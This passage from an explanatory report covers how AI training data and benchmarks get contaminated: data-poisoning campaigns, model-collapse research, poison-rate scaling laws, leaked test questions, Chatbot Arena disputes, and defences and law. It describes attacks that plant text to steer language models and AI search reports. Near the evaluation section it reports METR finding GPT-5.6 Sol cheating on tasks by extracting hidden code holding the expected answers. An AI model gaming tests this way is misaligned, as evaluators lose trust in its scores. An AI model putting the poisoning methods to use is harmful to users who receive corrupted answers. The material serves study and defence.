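| All share | 3.39% | 3.43% |

Each reviewer earns slightly more by sharing, whatever the others do, so all 20 share, and each ends up with 3.43% instead of 5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The first reviewer to share gains a little from the payment, while the other 19 bear most of the new competition from the AI. The platform, which had no AI revenue before, now keeps about 31% of the total.

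A creator gains by sharing only if ρ is greater than x divided by the sum of X and the AI quality that the others' shared content already provides. In the example, that threshold is 5% for the first reviewer to share and 3.4% for the last. With a 4% payout, all 20 reviewers would keep sharing once everyone was doing so, but none would go first. The threshold is higher for big creators. If a single union controlled all 20 reviewers' work, its threshold would be 100%, so it would not gain by sharing for any smaller payout.

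In Keinan and Ben-Porat's full model, creators also choose how much effort to put into quality, so the platform doesn't always want to pay them as little as possible. In their simulations, a higher payout led to better content, which attracts more users. The model assumes that the AI attracts no users of its own and can only divide the existing audience. If it drew in new users, sharing might leave creators better off. The model also assumes that creators can refuse to share their content. On the open web, a developer may take it anyway, which is why some owners want a way to punish developers who do.

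### Consent and collateral damage

The main argument for spoiling data is that developers took people's work without asking or paying. On this view, artists who alter their own pictures owe nothing to a company that copies their work against their wishes. Hardt and colleagues describe collective action as "decidedly not adversarial", because its members are legitimately pursuing their own interests with their own data. Some writers ask whether poisoning could be a new form of civil disobedience. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) finds it hard to see such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

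The main objection is that the damage reaches people other than the intended targets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". If Poison Fountain worked, some of the bugs would end up in software for people who had never copied anyone's work. A large company may also be better able to filter out bad data than a university building an open corpus, so the projects could do the most harm to the developers their supporters least want to stop.

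These objections are stronger against some methods than others. Glaze makes a picture less useful for imitating one artist and barely changes how it looks to people, while Nightshade is meant to affect what a model draws for all its users. A trap that only crawlers visit adds little to what people read, but invented news on a public forum can mislead its readers and distort the answers AI systems give. Those answers can reach people who had done nothing to the forum's members, such as those who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead.

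Withholding data can leave gaps in the shared record, though it adds nothing false. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, grants that AI crawlers strain websites and that publishers understandably fear losing income. But she objects that blocking automated visitors also hurts journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of web pages. A site can block an AI company's crawler by name and still admit the Internet Archive's. It can't block Common Crawl for AI developers alone, because they train on the same archive that researchers used to count the Pravda network's pages.

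## What contamination does to quality and to test scores

Poison Fountain's members set out to make models worse, but most of the unwanted text in training corpora gets there without anyone intending harm. A dog-walking business that has a chatbot write its web page may make later models slightly worse, while a student who posts a test question on a forum to ask for help may make them look better than they are.

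### How rare cases disappear

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training language models on their own output can lead to model collapse, in which the text they produce loses variety and eventually no longer resembles the original training data. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it to match the results. Any particular number has a 16% chance of never coming up, and there is a 73% chance that at least one number is missing. A missing number gets a probability of zero, so it can't come up again, and the next ten rolls may lose another.

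Text loses its rare cases in much the same way. Suppose one kettle review in a thousand mentions that the Varnley's lid jams, and one in ten mentions that the kettle is noisy. If a model that has learned these rates exactly writes a thousand new reviews, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the lid, but some will almost certainly mention the noise. The next model, trained only on the new reviews, may therefore not learn that the lid jams, yet still write reviews that seem normal.

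Real language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but unlike the die, they may fit their training data imperfectly, because they are too small or because training didn't find the best parameters. Models trained on their text then learn these errors. In later experiments, quality fell faster when the text was generated at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely words more strongly.

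Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the losses fall hardest on communities with little text online, because their languages and customs are the rare cases.

### Keeping the original data

Most early experiments on collapse discarded the old data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that real training data tend to accumulate. They pointed out that Meta trained successive generations of its Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens.

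One experiment compared replacing training data with adding to it, using small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. The first model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next was trained from scratch on either that collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error rose over the generations at every model size, and by the eighth generation one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, error stayed level or fell.

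The accumulated collections were also larger, which could have explained the result. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version in which the collection grew just as fast, but each round's machine-written stories replaced everything before them. Quality still declined, though more slowly, so much of the benefit came from keeping the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first data but doesn't compare human writing with machine writing.

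The mathematics is easiest to see in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each model generates new data from its fitted line, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. If the first model's error is E, the error after n generations is

replacing the data: E × n

accumulating the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When new data replace the old, each generation adds its full random error. If the data accumulate instead, the nth generation's data make up only 1/n of the total, so their noise moves the fitted line only 1/n as far. The error is a squared distance, so that generation adds only 1/n² as much. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645. The table starts from an error of 0.1.

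| Generation | Replace the data | Replace, but with ever more machine-written data | Accumulate all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | about 0.23 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 2.0 | about 0.36 | 0.160 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.165 |

Keeping the original data prevents runaway error in this model, but it doesn't make the machine-written data harmless. After 20 generations the dataset is 20 times its original size, and the error has risen to 0.160. If all the data had been real, the error would have fallen below 0.005. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding by Kazdan and colleagues, that accumulating synthetic data produces a worse model than training on real data alone.

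Rare details can also fade even when the original data remain in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates pictures of faces, and its error still rose slowly with accumulated data. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but features such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

### A floor under the error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and the dataset keeps growing. In the simplest case they analyse, again a linear regression, the error for a large dataset is approximately

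error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features the model uses, σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the truth. Adding data shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, so the error can't fall below p²c².

The table takes 100 features, noise of 1 and very poor synthetic data, with c² = 1.

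| Synthetic share | Error with 1 million examples | Error with 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 24% | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Dohmatob and colleagues correctly conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that adding more data eventually stops helping. But the error floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so it is 576 times lower at 1% than at 24%. A developer would notice it only after gathering enough data to push the ordinary error down to that level. Better synthetic data also lower the floor, and perfect synthetic data, with c² = 0, remove it.

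This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the two groups mean different things by collapse. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, collapse means that the error grows without limit over the generations, which doesn't happen if the data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues use the word for an error that stops falling as the data grow, which happens if a fixed share of the data is wrong. The error can stop falling without growing indefinitely, as it does in the regression that ends at 0.165. The term has other meanings too, including a narrowing of output to a few typical examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a 2025 argument that researchers have used the term for several distinct failures.

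Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem in this theory. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. A developer also has to know which examples are synthetic before it can weight them.

Experiments with language models show less than the theory predicts. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories, some of them written by a similar model. Even moderate amounts of model-written text slowed the improvement that normally comes with more training text. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but it didn't stop in this experiment. It did level off in simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits.

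When trained on synthetic stories alone, larger models did better with fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than about 30 billion. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) had earlier described other ways synthetic data could disrupt the usual gains from scale, including the "un-learning" of skills.

Fresh human writing helps prevent model collapse by lowering the synthetic share of training data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding new real data in every round prevented collapse. Developers will have a harder time finding such data if people write less of the web themselves.

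### A quarter of the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest release contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

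Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so counting the pages they flag would give a biased figure. Visokay and colleagues estimated how often two detectors wrongly flag human writing by using pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. They used labelled examples to estimate how often the detectors miss AI text, then corrected the counts for both kinds of error. The correction allows for differences in language, page length and type of site.

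The increase is concentrated on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and personal pages. The two least-linked groups account for about 79% of it. In the least-linked group, 27.5% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. English pages were more likely to contain AI text than pages in other languages. That is mildly reassuring for the communities Jarvis and colleagues worry about, although an average over all other languages is weak evidence about the smallest ones.

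Higher estimates usually measure something else. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of up to 74%, but this is a projection that covers only newly indexed pages and counts any AI modification. New pages have a higher share of AI text than a crawl that also contains years of older pages. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of roughly 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, and more than 5% for new English Wikipedia articles.

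Even the 24% is not the p in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, because it is a share of pages that includes human drafts AI only polished, and the facts in those drafts may be as good as before. Filtering also changes the share, in a direction that is hard to guess. A developer who favours well-linked sites would lower it, but a quality classifier might raise it by scoring a chatbot's fluent prose above a person's careless typing.

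So far, nobody has shown that machine-written text has damaged a leading model. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the published evidence on recent models "mixed". Models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, while the machine-written share of the web rose from a few per cent to a quarter, so a dramatic collapse hasn't happened. But larger gains from better methods and more computing power could be masking a smaller loss. Finding it would mean training two otherwise identical large models, one with the machine-written pages and one with human writing in their place. Checking only average scores could miss the loss, because models lose rare knowledge first.

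### When part of the text is gibberish

A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary performance intact, but a saboteur wants to make the model much worse at everything. Halder and colleagues measured how this general damage grows with the poison rate.

Researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing planted conversations. The assistant's replies in those conversations were gibberish in some runs and French translations of English documents in others. For each poisoned model, they also trained a clean one of the same design on the same number of tokens, then compared the two on ordinary text with nothing planted in it.

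The comparison uses perplexity, which is higher when a model finds text harder to predict. If poisoning raises it from 20 to 21, the relative increase, Δ, is 5%. Halder and colleagues found that the increase approximately follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades when there is less poison. Suppose a poison rate of 1% raises perplexity by 5%. A rate of 0.01% would then have these effects:

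| Exponent a | Rise in perplexity at a poison rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.0005% |

If the loss is a smooth function of the model's parameters, the damage should grow with the square of the poison rate, an exponent of 2. For example, a model with a single parameter, θ, might have a loss of θ² on clean text and (θ − 1)² on poisoned text. Training on clean text alone gives θ = 0. With a poison rate of ε, training minimises (1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)², which gives θ = ε. The loss on clean text therefore rises from 0 to ε², so doubling the poison rate quadruples the damage. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small shift in θ raises it very little. The squared share in Dohmatob and colleagues' error floor arises in the same way.

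Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for smooth problems in general, as long as clean training ends at a proper minimum. A model that stops short of the minimum is still on a slope, which can give an exponent of 1. Neither case produces the fractional exponents they measured, so the smoothness assumption must fail.

Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry a good deal of the information. Suppose a learner limits the influence of any one example to a cap, τ. A low cap throws away information from the rare clean examples, while a high cap gives each poisoned example more power. In one version of their model, with the constants set to 1, the damage is

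(1/τ + ετ)²

The first term is the clean information lost and the second is the influence of the poison. At a poison rate of 1%, the best cap is 10 and the damage is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04. At 0.01%, the best cap is 100 and the damage is 0.0004. Cutting the poison to a hundredth therefore cuts the damage to a hundredth, an exponent of 1. Under the smooth theory, the damage would fall to a ten-thousandth. As the tails get thinner, the exponent rises through fractional values toward 2.

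The exponent can be lower still when data are scarce. If each feature of the world appears in only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can outweigh them for any feature it affects. The exponent is then 0.5 for the same tail, so a hundredth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. Simulations of the model matched both predictions. This resembles the advantage that planted pages have on subjects few people write about, although here the scarcity is in the training data and the harm is to general quality.

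Halder and colleagues suggest that in real training, the limited length of the run acts as the cap. Training picks up strong patterns quickly and weak ones slowly, so many weak patterns are only partly learned when the run ends. The researchers present this as a possible mechanism and say several of its assumptions still need testing.

The measured exponent was near 1 early in training. It then rose above 1 in the larger models but fell towards 0 in the smaller ones, so the damage there depended less on the amount of poison. At the end of a standard training budget, both C and a were higher in larger models.

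A higher C makes large models look more fragile, but a higher exponent reduces the damage to them when the poison rate is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perplexity rises by 0.5 × ε^0.8 in a small model and 2 × ε^1.2 in a large one. At a poison rate of 10%, the rises are about 8% in the small model and 13% in the large one. At 0.1%, they are about 0.2% and 0.05%. Whether real models show this reversal depends on their fitted values and on whether the law holds at such low rates. Halder and colleagues warn that it may not.

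The law is discouraging for a group like Poison Fountain because general damage depends on the poison's share of the corpus, whereas a backdoor may need only a fixed number of documents. If the exponent is 1 or more, as in the larger models, making the corpus ten times as long cuts the damage from the same planted text to a tenth or less. However, these experiments used gibberish and French, and faulty code that looks correct might do more harm per token.

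### Questions that leak into training data

Leaked test questions change a model's score without changing the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on a test without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it has memorised those answers, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. A better model that had never trained on the questions and scored 65% would rank below it.

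Most leaks of test questions into training data need no bad intent. Researchers publish a test so others can use it, people copy the questions into tutorials and forum threads, and crawlers collect the copies. A developer could also train on the questions deliberately. The score looks the same either way, so proving intent takes other evidence, such as internal records.

A developer who has the training corpus can search it for long runs of words from the test. This search finds exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases, which may help a model just as much. Some test makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove them, but this helps only if people who copy the questions also copy the string.

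Outsiders can usually query a model but not inspect its training data. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, as DFRLab did with the opening of an RT article. A match is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but the lack of a match is little evidence that it wasn't.

Another method of detecting contamination uses the order of a test's questions. A model that has never trained on the test file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If the published order is more probable than each of 99 random shuffles, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 100. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't offer.

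One way to test whether contamination has inflated a model's score is to write new questions of equal difficulty. If the model does worse on them, some of its old score came from familiarity with the old questions. Researchers at the data company Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Leakage had therefore inflated some scores, but it didn't explain the general progress. This method depends on matching the difficulty closely, since a slightly harder new test would make every model look contaminated.

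### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A test with no fixed questions can't leak in the usual way. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes one such test, Chatbot Arena, where visitors type any request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating through essentially the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into predicted choices. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The paper also warns that developers can still fit their models to the formats and subjects popular with the Arena's visitors.

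*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused the Arena of giving a few developers a further advantage by letting them test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper studied. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions of models on the real Arena and found gains even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

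Picking the best of ten versions raises a score partly through luck and partly because voters prefer some versions to others. If ten identical models received about 3,000 votes each, their ratings would differ slightly by chance, and the highest would be about 10 points above the average. A gain of 100 points must therefore come mostly from real differences between the versions, unless they have very few votes.

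New votes on the public version gradually remove the effect of luck from a model's score, but not the effect of a real tendency to please voters. Whether that tendency counts as ability is a matter of judgement. GPT-4o's flattery and Meta's experiment with heart reactions both show that people can reward answers that serve them less well.

The Arena's operators disputed the paper's account and said private testing was open to every developer. Choosing the best version was deliberate, but the Arena's policy at the time allowed it.

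Meta's Llama 4 had brought the issue to public attention that April. Meta advertised a rating that put the model second on the Arena, but voters had judged a version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the Arena added it. Meta had labelled the tested version as experimental, so this wasn't outright concealment, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have expected the released model to be much more popular with voters than it was.

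Outsiders can distort the ratings too. The Arena hides the models' names, but a voter who recognises a model by its style can vote for it every time. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 honest votes against equally rated rivals. Adding 300 rigged votes would raise its win rate to 54.5%, which is worth about 32 rating points. Near the top of a leaderboard, where ratings are close together, that could move it up several places. In 2025, researchers simulated rigging by replaying past Arena votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. The simulations don't show that any company has rigged votes.

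### Answers that models already know

A test of invention is especially easy to contaminate, because once the solution is published, the test no longer works for any later model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents can invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which people had recently developed. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

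The comparison depends on the models having had no exposure to the human paper, which came out in January 2026. Among models without that exposure, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, reaching 15% of the human technique's gain, while Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the technique did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

The newer models may have improved because they are better at research or because they had a better idea of where to look, and we can't tell which from their scores alone. Nobody leaked anything. The scientists published their work and developers trained on recent text, as both normally do. To keep the test going, Epoch AI would have to find another discovery that the latest models haven't read about, and then another for the models after those.

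Models can also obtain answers during the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, it submitted code that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

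The score would have been unreliable even if the training data had been clean. METR reports that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may hide an ability to solve some of the tasks honestly.

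## Defences, platform rules and law

Developers can screen text before a model learns from it or reads it, limit how much any one text can influence the result, or try to undo the damage later. Search companies and governments can also act against people who plant manipulative text. Most of these measures sacrifice some legitimate text, because convincing fakes resemble it and a filter that removes them tends to remove some of it too.

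### Cleaning the training corpus

A provenance record lists each document's source, when it was collected and how it was processed. Keeping one takes little extra work, since Common Crawl already stores the address and time of every capture. The record is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a site turns out to have served faulty code to crawlers, the record shows which corpora contain its pages and which models were trained on them. It doesn't show who wrote a comment, so praise planted under a newspaper article is listed under the newspaper's address.

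An audit searches an archive for problems the auditors already know to look for, before anyone trains a model on it. DFRLab counted the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl this way, and Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had bought up expired domains.

Developers can also search for planted patterns without knowing who planted them, but some attacks leave clearer traces than others. Long runs of random tokens are easy to find because they are hard to predict. A rare trigger is suspicious if it occurs in hundreds of unrelated documents and similar text always follows it. A check for repeated passages would catch five hundred copies of one comment, while a comparison of whole documents misses them. But an attacker can have a chatbot write five hundred different comments, and a fake customer's opinion in ordinary prose has none of these traces.

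False alarms do less harm here than in most kinds of detection, because the developer can discard flagged documents without checking them. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, 250 of them planted, and a filter catches 90% of the planted ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 10 million documents to catch 225. That is too many to check by hand, but discarding them all removes only a thousandth of the corpus. The attacker can respond by planting ten times as many documents, so that 250 still get through. For someone posting comments, that would mean about 63,000 successful posts instead of 6,300. The losses from filtering may also be uneven, since a filter for odd language will remove more dialect, poetry and text from small communities.

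Removing the influence of text after training is harder, because retraining a large model is very expensive. In 2024, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested cheaper, approximate methods on image classifiers and language models that they had poisoned. The methods failed to remove the effects, even with a fairly large computing budget. Both retraining and the approximate methods require the developer to know which documents to remove. Further training against a bad behaviour doesn't require this, but it works best on behaviours the developer already suspects.

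### Splitting the data and voting

Unlike these methods, a certified defence comes with a proof that an attack up to a certain size can't change the result. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published one for classifiers. The developer uses a hash of each training example to assign it to a group, trains a separate model on each group, and takes the models' most common answer as the result.

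Each planted document ends up in one group, so it can change at most one vote. Turning a vote for the right answer into a vote for a wrong one shrinks the lead by two. Ignoring ties, the result is therefore safe as long as

lead in votes > 2 × number of planted documents

To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. If there are exactly 501, they must all agree. With 1,001 models, a vote of 751 to 250 is enough, because changing 250 votes would still leave a majority of 501 to 500.

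On handwritten digit recognition, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test results against more than 500 planted images. On a harder set of small colour photographs, they could guarantee half against nine. Each model trains on only a small part of the data, and on a hard task such models make more mistakes and disagree more often.

Splitting the training data this way would harm a language model much more. Dividing 10 trillion tokens among 501 models gives each about 20 billion, which suits a model of roughly 1 billion parameters. Running all of them would take about as much compute as running one model with 500 billion parameters, but none of them would be nearly as capable. They would also rarely agree on open-ended text, where many next words are acceptable. And if no set of 250 documents can change the system's output, the system also can't learn something found in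 only 250 honest documents, so it would lose most of the rare knowledge that makes a large corpus worth having.

Later defences still have models vote, but they divide the training data differently. In 2022, Wenxiao Wang, Levine and Feizi let the models' training sets overlap, which improved the guarantees somewhat. TextGuard splits the words of each text among groups so that a trigger reaches only a few of the models, but it applies to classifiers, not chatbots.

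RobustRAG, from 2024, applies voting to retrieved pages. The model answers from each page separately, and the software combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one page. This needs no extra training, and ten pages are far easier to manage than 501 models, though the model has to run once for each page. The method also assumes that most of the pages are honest, so it fails if one agency's ten blogs are the only pages about hot tubs for sciatica.

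### Filtering what AI search reads

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested defences at three stages against their own attack, which gets an invented business into research reports by adding a short text to a forum page.

The simplest defence was to block eight sites that carry user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The researchers ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without the block.

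| Average per report | All sources | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |

Blocking those sites stops any attack that depends on them, but not attacks through other forums or through ordinary sites that someone has hacked. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it worked from fewer pages.

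Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the loss they measured was tiny. They doubt their measure, because another language model assigned the scores and mostly rewarded good writing. Their doubt seems fair. Somebody who wants to cancel a Comcast subscription may learn more from one customer who managed it than from several polished help pages, and a score for coverage and depth could easily fail to reflect the difference. Blocking might also affect OmniThink more than Co-STORM, since OmniThink retrieves only about six pages per question to begin with.

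A developer could instead screen search results for signs of manipulation. Using a language model to check only the user-generated results would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, and checking every result would increase it by 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues worked out these figures but didn't test how accurately a model would detect manipulation.

They did test three less compute-intensive methods based on how predictable a text is, using 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. Given one snippet of each kind, the methods picked the planted one 62–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The planted snippets were also more fluent, so a standard filter, which discards text that is unusually hard to predict, would have thrown out real people's comments and kept the advertising.

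The last test measured how similar the finished reports were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Poisoned reports scored 0.86–0.89 against the clean report on the same question, while clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72–0.80 against each other. A filter that looks for reports unlike others on their topic would therefore miss the attack. The comparison slightly favours the attacker, because two answers to the same question should be more alike than answers to different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test. Even so, one extra recommendation changes little in a 500-word report, and a developer has no clean copy to compare it with.

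### Detecting optimised pages

In *GEO-Flag* (2026), Chu, Leng and colleagues address how to recognise pages rewritten to attract AI citations. They built GEOFlagBench, a set of 3,200 texts on health, finance, technology and travel, starting from 400 pages written before October 2022, when nobody was yet writing for chatbots. For each page, they made one version with AI-polished grammar and had AI write another from a summary. The originals and these versions make up the 1,200 ordinary texts. The other 2,000 are optimised versions made with eight methods, one of which relied on human editors.

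Several existing detectors had high average F1 scores, partly because most of the test pages were optimised. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that were optimised with the share of optimised pages that the detector caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector, which only counts words and pairs of words, scored 0.880, while flagging every page would have scored 0.770.

The averages also hid a serious flaw. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, scored 0.876, but its error rates imply it wrongly flagged about 81% of ordinary AI-written pages, compared with about 4% of ordinary pages written by people. It was mostly detecting AI writing, as its makers intended. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 98.7% of pages that openly tried to manipulate a ranking, but only 3.7% of those that human editors had optimised.

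Chu and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of texts, penalising it unless it scored an optimised page at least 2 points above its original and a merely polished page the same as its original. If an original scores 0.5, its optimised version 1.5 and its polished version 0.8, the penalty is 1.3, made up of 1 for the optimised version's shortfall and 0.3 for the polished version's difference from the original. Training adjusts the detector to reduce this penalty. Because both texts in a pair have the same original author, the detector gains little from guessing whether that author was a person or a machine. F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.944 for the same underlying model.

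The researchers then ran their detector on 10,095 live pages that Google Search or Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of them, and 16.4% of those with a stated modification date in 2026.

Those figures are probably too high. The test results imply that the detector still wrongly flags about 12% of ordinary AI-written pages and 1% of human ones. If a quarter of the ordinary live pages were AI-written, it would flag about 3.5% of ordinary pages by mistake, and the true share of optimised pages would be closer to 6%. Growth in AI writing could also explain part of the rise over time.

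A search company would have to decide what to do with a flagged page. The detector might flag Varnley's accurate product page but miss a plainly written lie on a forum. Chu and colleagues also checked the sources that flagged pages cite and rated 69% of the citations hard to verify. But they didn't check unflagged pages, so it isn't clear that citations on optimised pages are any harder to verify.

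### Google's spam rules

A search company can also penalise the site owner. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its spam policies, and a site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results. The wording of these policies has covered AI answers since May 2026. That month, Google (2026) also published a guide to the kinds of optimisation it accepts. The guide stresses original content and tries to correct "misconceptions" about GEO.

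Older rules against hidden text, unlabelled paid links and mass-generated pages that add nothing for readers fit the new tactics well. Another rule covers outside content that a site hosts mainly to exploit its own good ranking. This matters because planted pages do much better on old, well-linked sites than on new ones. However, the rule exempts forums and press-release services, and in the European Economic Area Google doesn't penalise the offending pages, though it may rank them separately from the rest of the site.

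Some evidence suggests that Google has become harder to fool with self-serving lists. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test of 100 queries about business software by Lily Ray, a search consultant. Some companies had published "best of" pages in which they ranked themselves first. In 83% of the AI answers that cited such a page, Google left the company out of its recommendations, so a company's own page could be cited in an answer that recommends its rivals. Ray sells advice to companies that Google has penalised. The figure also doesn't show how often Google would have recommended these companies without the lists.

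Comments on other people's sites are harder to police. Google can hardly remove Reddit from its results because of one false post, and the thread may rank well because everything else in it is useful. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) argues that the Cornell study shows why enforcement at the source is difficult. Google leaves much of this work to the sites, where moderators, many of them unpaid, do most of it. In October 2026, Google extended its advice on preventing user-generated spam to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps, according to *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026).

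### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name in *Article 15* (European Commission). Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. The article also requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, where a system's biased outputs can influence its later inputs. This is close to the problem of endogenous data.

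But Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that recommends kettles. Even for high-risk systems, the duty hasn't taken effect yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as simplification. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

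General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have lighter duties. Their developers must document where their data came from, how they filtered it and how they detect unsuitable sources (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*). They must also publish a summary that lists the websites from which they took the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, call this "transparency in aggregate", since an outsider can learn that a model trained on a forum but not which of its comments passed the filters.

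*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also examines Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't mention data poisoning, so it is less clear how far a developer must go to keep planted web pages out of its training data. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as a risk but is voluntary.

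These rules all apply to the developer, but consumer law applies to the people who plant the text, at least when they are selling something. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones, with fines that can exceed $50,000 per violation. It also bans companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. If Varnley secretly ran a "best kettles" site, it would probably be breaking that rule even if the limescale figures were accurate. In the UK, writing or commissioning fake reviews has been illegal since April 2025, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps against fakes. The regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

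Neither law was written with chatbots in mind, and a company might argue that it wrote a post for software rather than for consumers. The argument looks weak for a forum post that anyone can read. It might be stronger for a page shown only to crawlers, although Google's rules forbid showing crawlers different content in order to mislead.

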